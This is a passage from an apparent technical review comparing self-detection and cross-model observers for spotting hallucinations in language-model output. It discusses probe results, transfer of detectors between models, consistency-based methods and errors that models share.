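| BERT, a pretrained model, with rules | 0.043 | 0.079 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

(The rules prevent impossible sequences, such as a continuation without a start.)

The observer achieved the best PR-AUC, 0.242 against 0.221 for self-detection. Gupta and Buscaldi take this as evidence that an observer can outperform self-detection, even when the observer is the smaller model. But self-detection had the higher PR-AUC with the two simpler classifiers, and the observer did not beat self-detection on F1 with any of the five classifiers.

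The test set also contained only 57 starts of hallucinations. With the best classifier, Mistral found about 12 of them and SmolLM2 about 11. Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier with a single random seed and describe the evidence as preliminary.

The choice of layers also affects the scores. Gupta and Buscaldi picked the layers in which average activations for correct and hallucinated text pointed in the most different directions. When they later tried ten random layers for SmolLM2 on its own answers, the simplest classifier's PR-AUC rose from 0.33 to 0.38. The first four classifiers had F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.44, higher than the Qwen observer's score with each of them but lower than Gemma 2's. They did not repeat the observer tests with random layers, so the observers' scores might have improved too.

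The fair test is missing one of its four combinations, Mistral detecting errors in SmolLM2's answers. With the best classifier in the table, the other three F1 scores are 0.35 for SmolLM2 on its own text, 0.28 for Mistral on its own text and 0.27 for SmolLM2 on Mistral's text. Detecting another model's errors would have the higher average F1 only if Mistral scored above 0.36 on SmolLM2's text. Mistral is the larger model, so either result seems possible.

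### Five models and five sets of answers

The experiment closest to a fair test is by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. It covers five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

1. Each model writes long answers to requests for facts, such as questions about medicine, famous people and court cases.
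2. Claude Sonnet 4 searches the web and marks each name, date or citation as supported or not.
3. Each model gets a probe, which learns from the labels on that model's own answers. The training also adjusts the model slightly, through small added sets of weights called LoRA adapters.
4. Each probe scores the test answers of all five models. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

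When a model read another model's answers, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the scores for self-detection, about 0.87 to 0.90. Self-detection's average advantage is therefore probably at most about 0.04. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect general signs of falsehood rather than signals specific to the model that wrote the answer.

Probes on larger models did better on every set of answers, although larger models also had more adapter weights to train. Every probe also did better on answers by smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest this is because a large model writes true statements that a smaller observer lacks the knowledge to recognise. The whole grid is needed because a study that only used large models to check small ones would combine both effects and make observers look better than they are.

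The readers tested by Singh and colleagues did not show this pattern. Of the six generators, GPT-4 made the errors that were easiest to detect for both readers with published results, each with an AUROC of 0.85. Those readers were given the source document, so they didn't need prior knowledge of the facts. How hard it is for an observer to find errors in a text seems to depend on the task as well as the generator's size.

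The training may have slightly favoured self-detection, because each probe was trained only on its own model's answers. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers by Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.02. That difference is small, but it could account for about half of a 0.04 advantage.

The adapters also complicate the comparison because they change the model that reads the text, so even in the self-detection cells, the reader is not exactly the model that wrote the answer. Probes without adapters would avoid this, and they did nearly as well on a model's own answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.87 without adapters and 0.90 with them.

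Claude's labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate check with known errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. Random mistakes in the labels pull every AUROC towards 0.5, which shrinks the differences between observers. The true gap between self-detection and detection by another model, whichever is better, could therefore be somewhat larger than the measured gap.

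When accuracy is this similar, the choice may depend on compute. A probe on the generator uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it can flag a false name as soon as the model writes it. An observer has to process the text separately, but it works with closed generators, and one observer can check the output of many.

### Moving a trained detector to another model

An observer's probe learns from the observer's own activations. Applying a probe trained on one model's activations to another's is much harder, because activations are long lists of numbers, and the seventeenth number in one model generally has nothing to do with the seventeenth in another. The lists may also differ in length.

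Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* with Llama-2-7B and Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama. The main test used passages with altered facts. One states, for example, that a human cell has 2 chromosomes, while the model has learned that the number is 46. Preferring 46 counts as a hallucination because it departs from the passage. Before the model answered, a linear classifier had to predict from the activations which number the model would prefer.

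A classifier trained on Goat's activations predicted Llama 2's hallucinations better than chance at every layer, but much worse than one trained on Llama 2's own activations. It probably beat chance because the two models have a common origin. Even within a single model, classifiers transferred poorly between this dataset and trivia questions, so some of what they learned was specific to the task.

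Probability-based detectors avoid mismatched activations, since a probability has the same meaning in every model. But models differ in how confident they are when they are wrong, and LOS-Net, the network trained on token probabilities, also needed some further training on a new generator before it beat simple scores.

This result is compatible with the success of observers in the experiment by Obeso and colleagues, because each probe there stayed on the model it was trained on and only the text changed. Although a probe may not transfer to another model, their test with Mistral-Small-24B suggests that researchers can label answers once and use them to train a new probe on each model.

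### Comparing several models' answers

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, compared self-consistency with cross-model consistency in the Mu-SHROOM competition. Their system works as follows:

1. Ask the original generator, or GPT-4o-mini, to answer the question again many times.
2. Match each token of the original answer with the most similar token in each new answer. In "It opened in 1934", for instance, "1934" might match "1932".
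3. Take the median similarity over all the new answers, and flag the token if this is below a threshold.
4. Flag a word if most of its tokens are flagged.

They chose a threshold for each generator using labelled answers. For the four languages without labelled answers, they borrowed thresholds from other languages. The table shows the average IoU with the human labels.

| | Ten languages with labels | Four languages without |
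|---|---|---|
| Mark every character | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| New answers by the original generator | 40.9% | 28.1% |
| New answers by GPT-4o-mini | 46.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini prompted to mark the errors | 51.7% | 49.9% |

GPT-4o-mini's answers were a better reference than the original generator's in nine of the ten languages with labels. The exception was Chinese, where marking every character as hallucinated did better than using either model's answers. In the languages without labels, using the original generator's answers did barely better than marking everything, apparently because a good threshold varied between generators.

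GPT-4o-mini also wrote more new answers per question, at least 120 against at least 30. This probably made little difference, because Wastl and colleagues found the method was stable with as few as five. The larger problem is that GPT-4o-mini is stronger than the generators, so its answers may have worked better because they were more often correct, not because they came from a different model. A fair test would also use the smaller generators' answers to check GPT-4o-mini's.

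The generator's ability may matter. For generators with more than 8 billion parameters, self-consistency almost always beat prompting GPT-4o-mini to mark the errors. Wastl and colleagues give Finnish, French, Swedish and Chinese as examples, but these are also the four languages in which marking every character as an error scores highest, at 45% to 54%. Marking too much text lowers the score less in these languages, so the larger generators' success may partly reflect how much of each answer was wrong.

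On average, prompting GPT-4o-mini to mark the errors worked better than comparing its answers with the original. The matching step may treat a correct phrase as suspicious because it is unusual, even though a reader can recognise that two different wordings are both correct.

### Errors that both models share

A second model doesn't help detect an error that it would make itself. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two models are likely to share a common misconception. If the generator and the observer have both wrongly learned that the bridge opened in 1934, the observer's surprisal is low, its activations may look normal, and its own answer matches the false one. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

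Suppose the generator gets 20% of questions wrong and the observer gets 10% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of questions, and the observer would correctly answer 90% of the questions the generator got wrong. If instead half of the observer's errors fell on questions the generator also got wrong, both would be wrong on 5%, and the observer would correctly answer only 75% of the questions the generator got wrong. The observer's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it is as a check.

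Shared errors can also affect labels that come from a language model. If that model has learned the same falsehood, it labels the false claim as correct, and the evaluation doesn't count the observer's failure to flag it as a mistake. Human labels, or labels based on web search like those of Obeso and colleagues, reduce this problem.

Two detectors with the same score may find different errors. Suppose self-detection and an observer each find 60 of 100 errors. If they find the same 60, using both adds nothing. If only 40 are the same, together they find 80, although they probably also raise more false alarms. The observer's average advantage could be close to zero in either case. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to record which errors each detector finds and test the detectors together at a fixed rate of false alarms.
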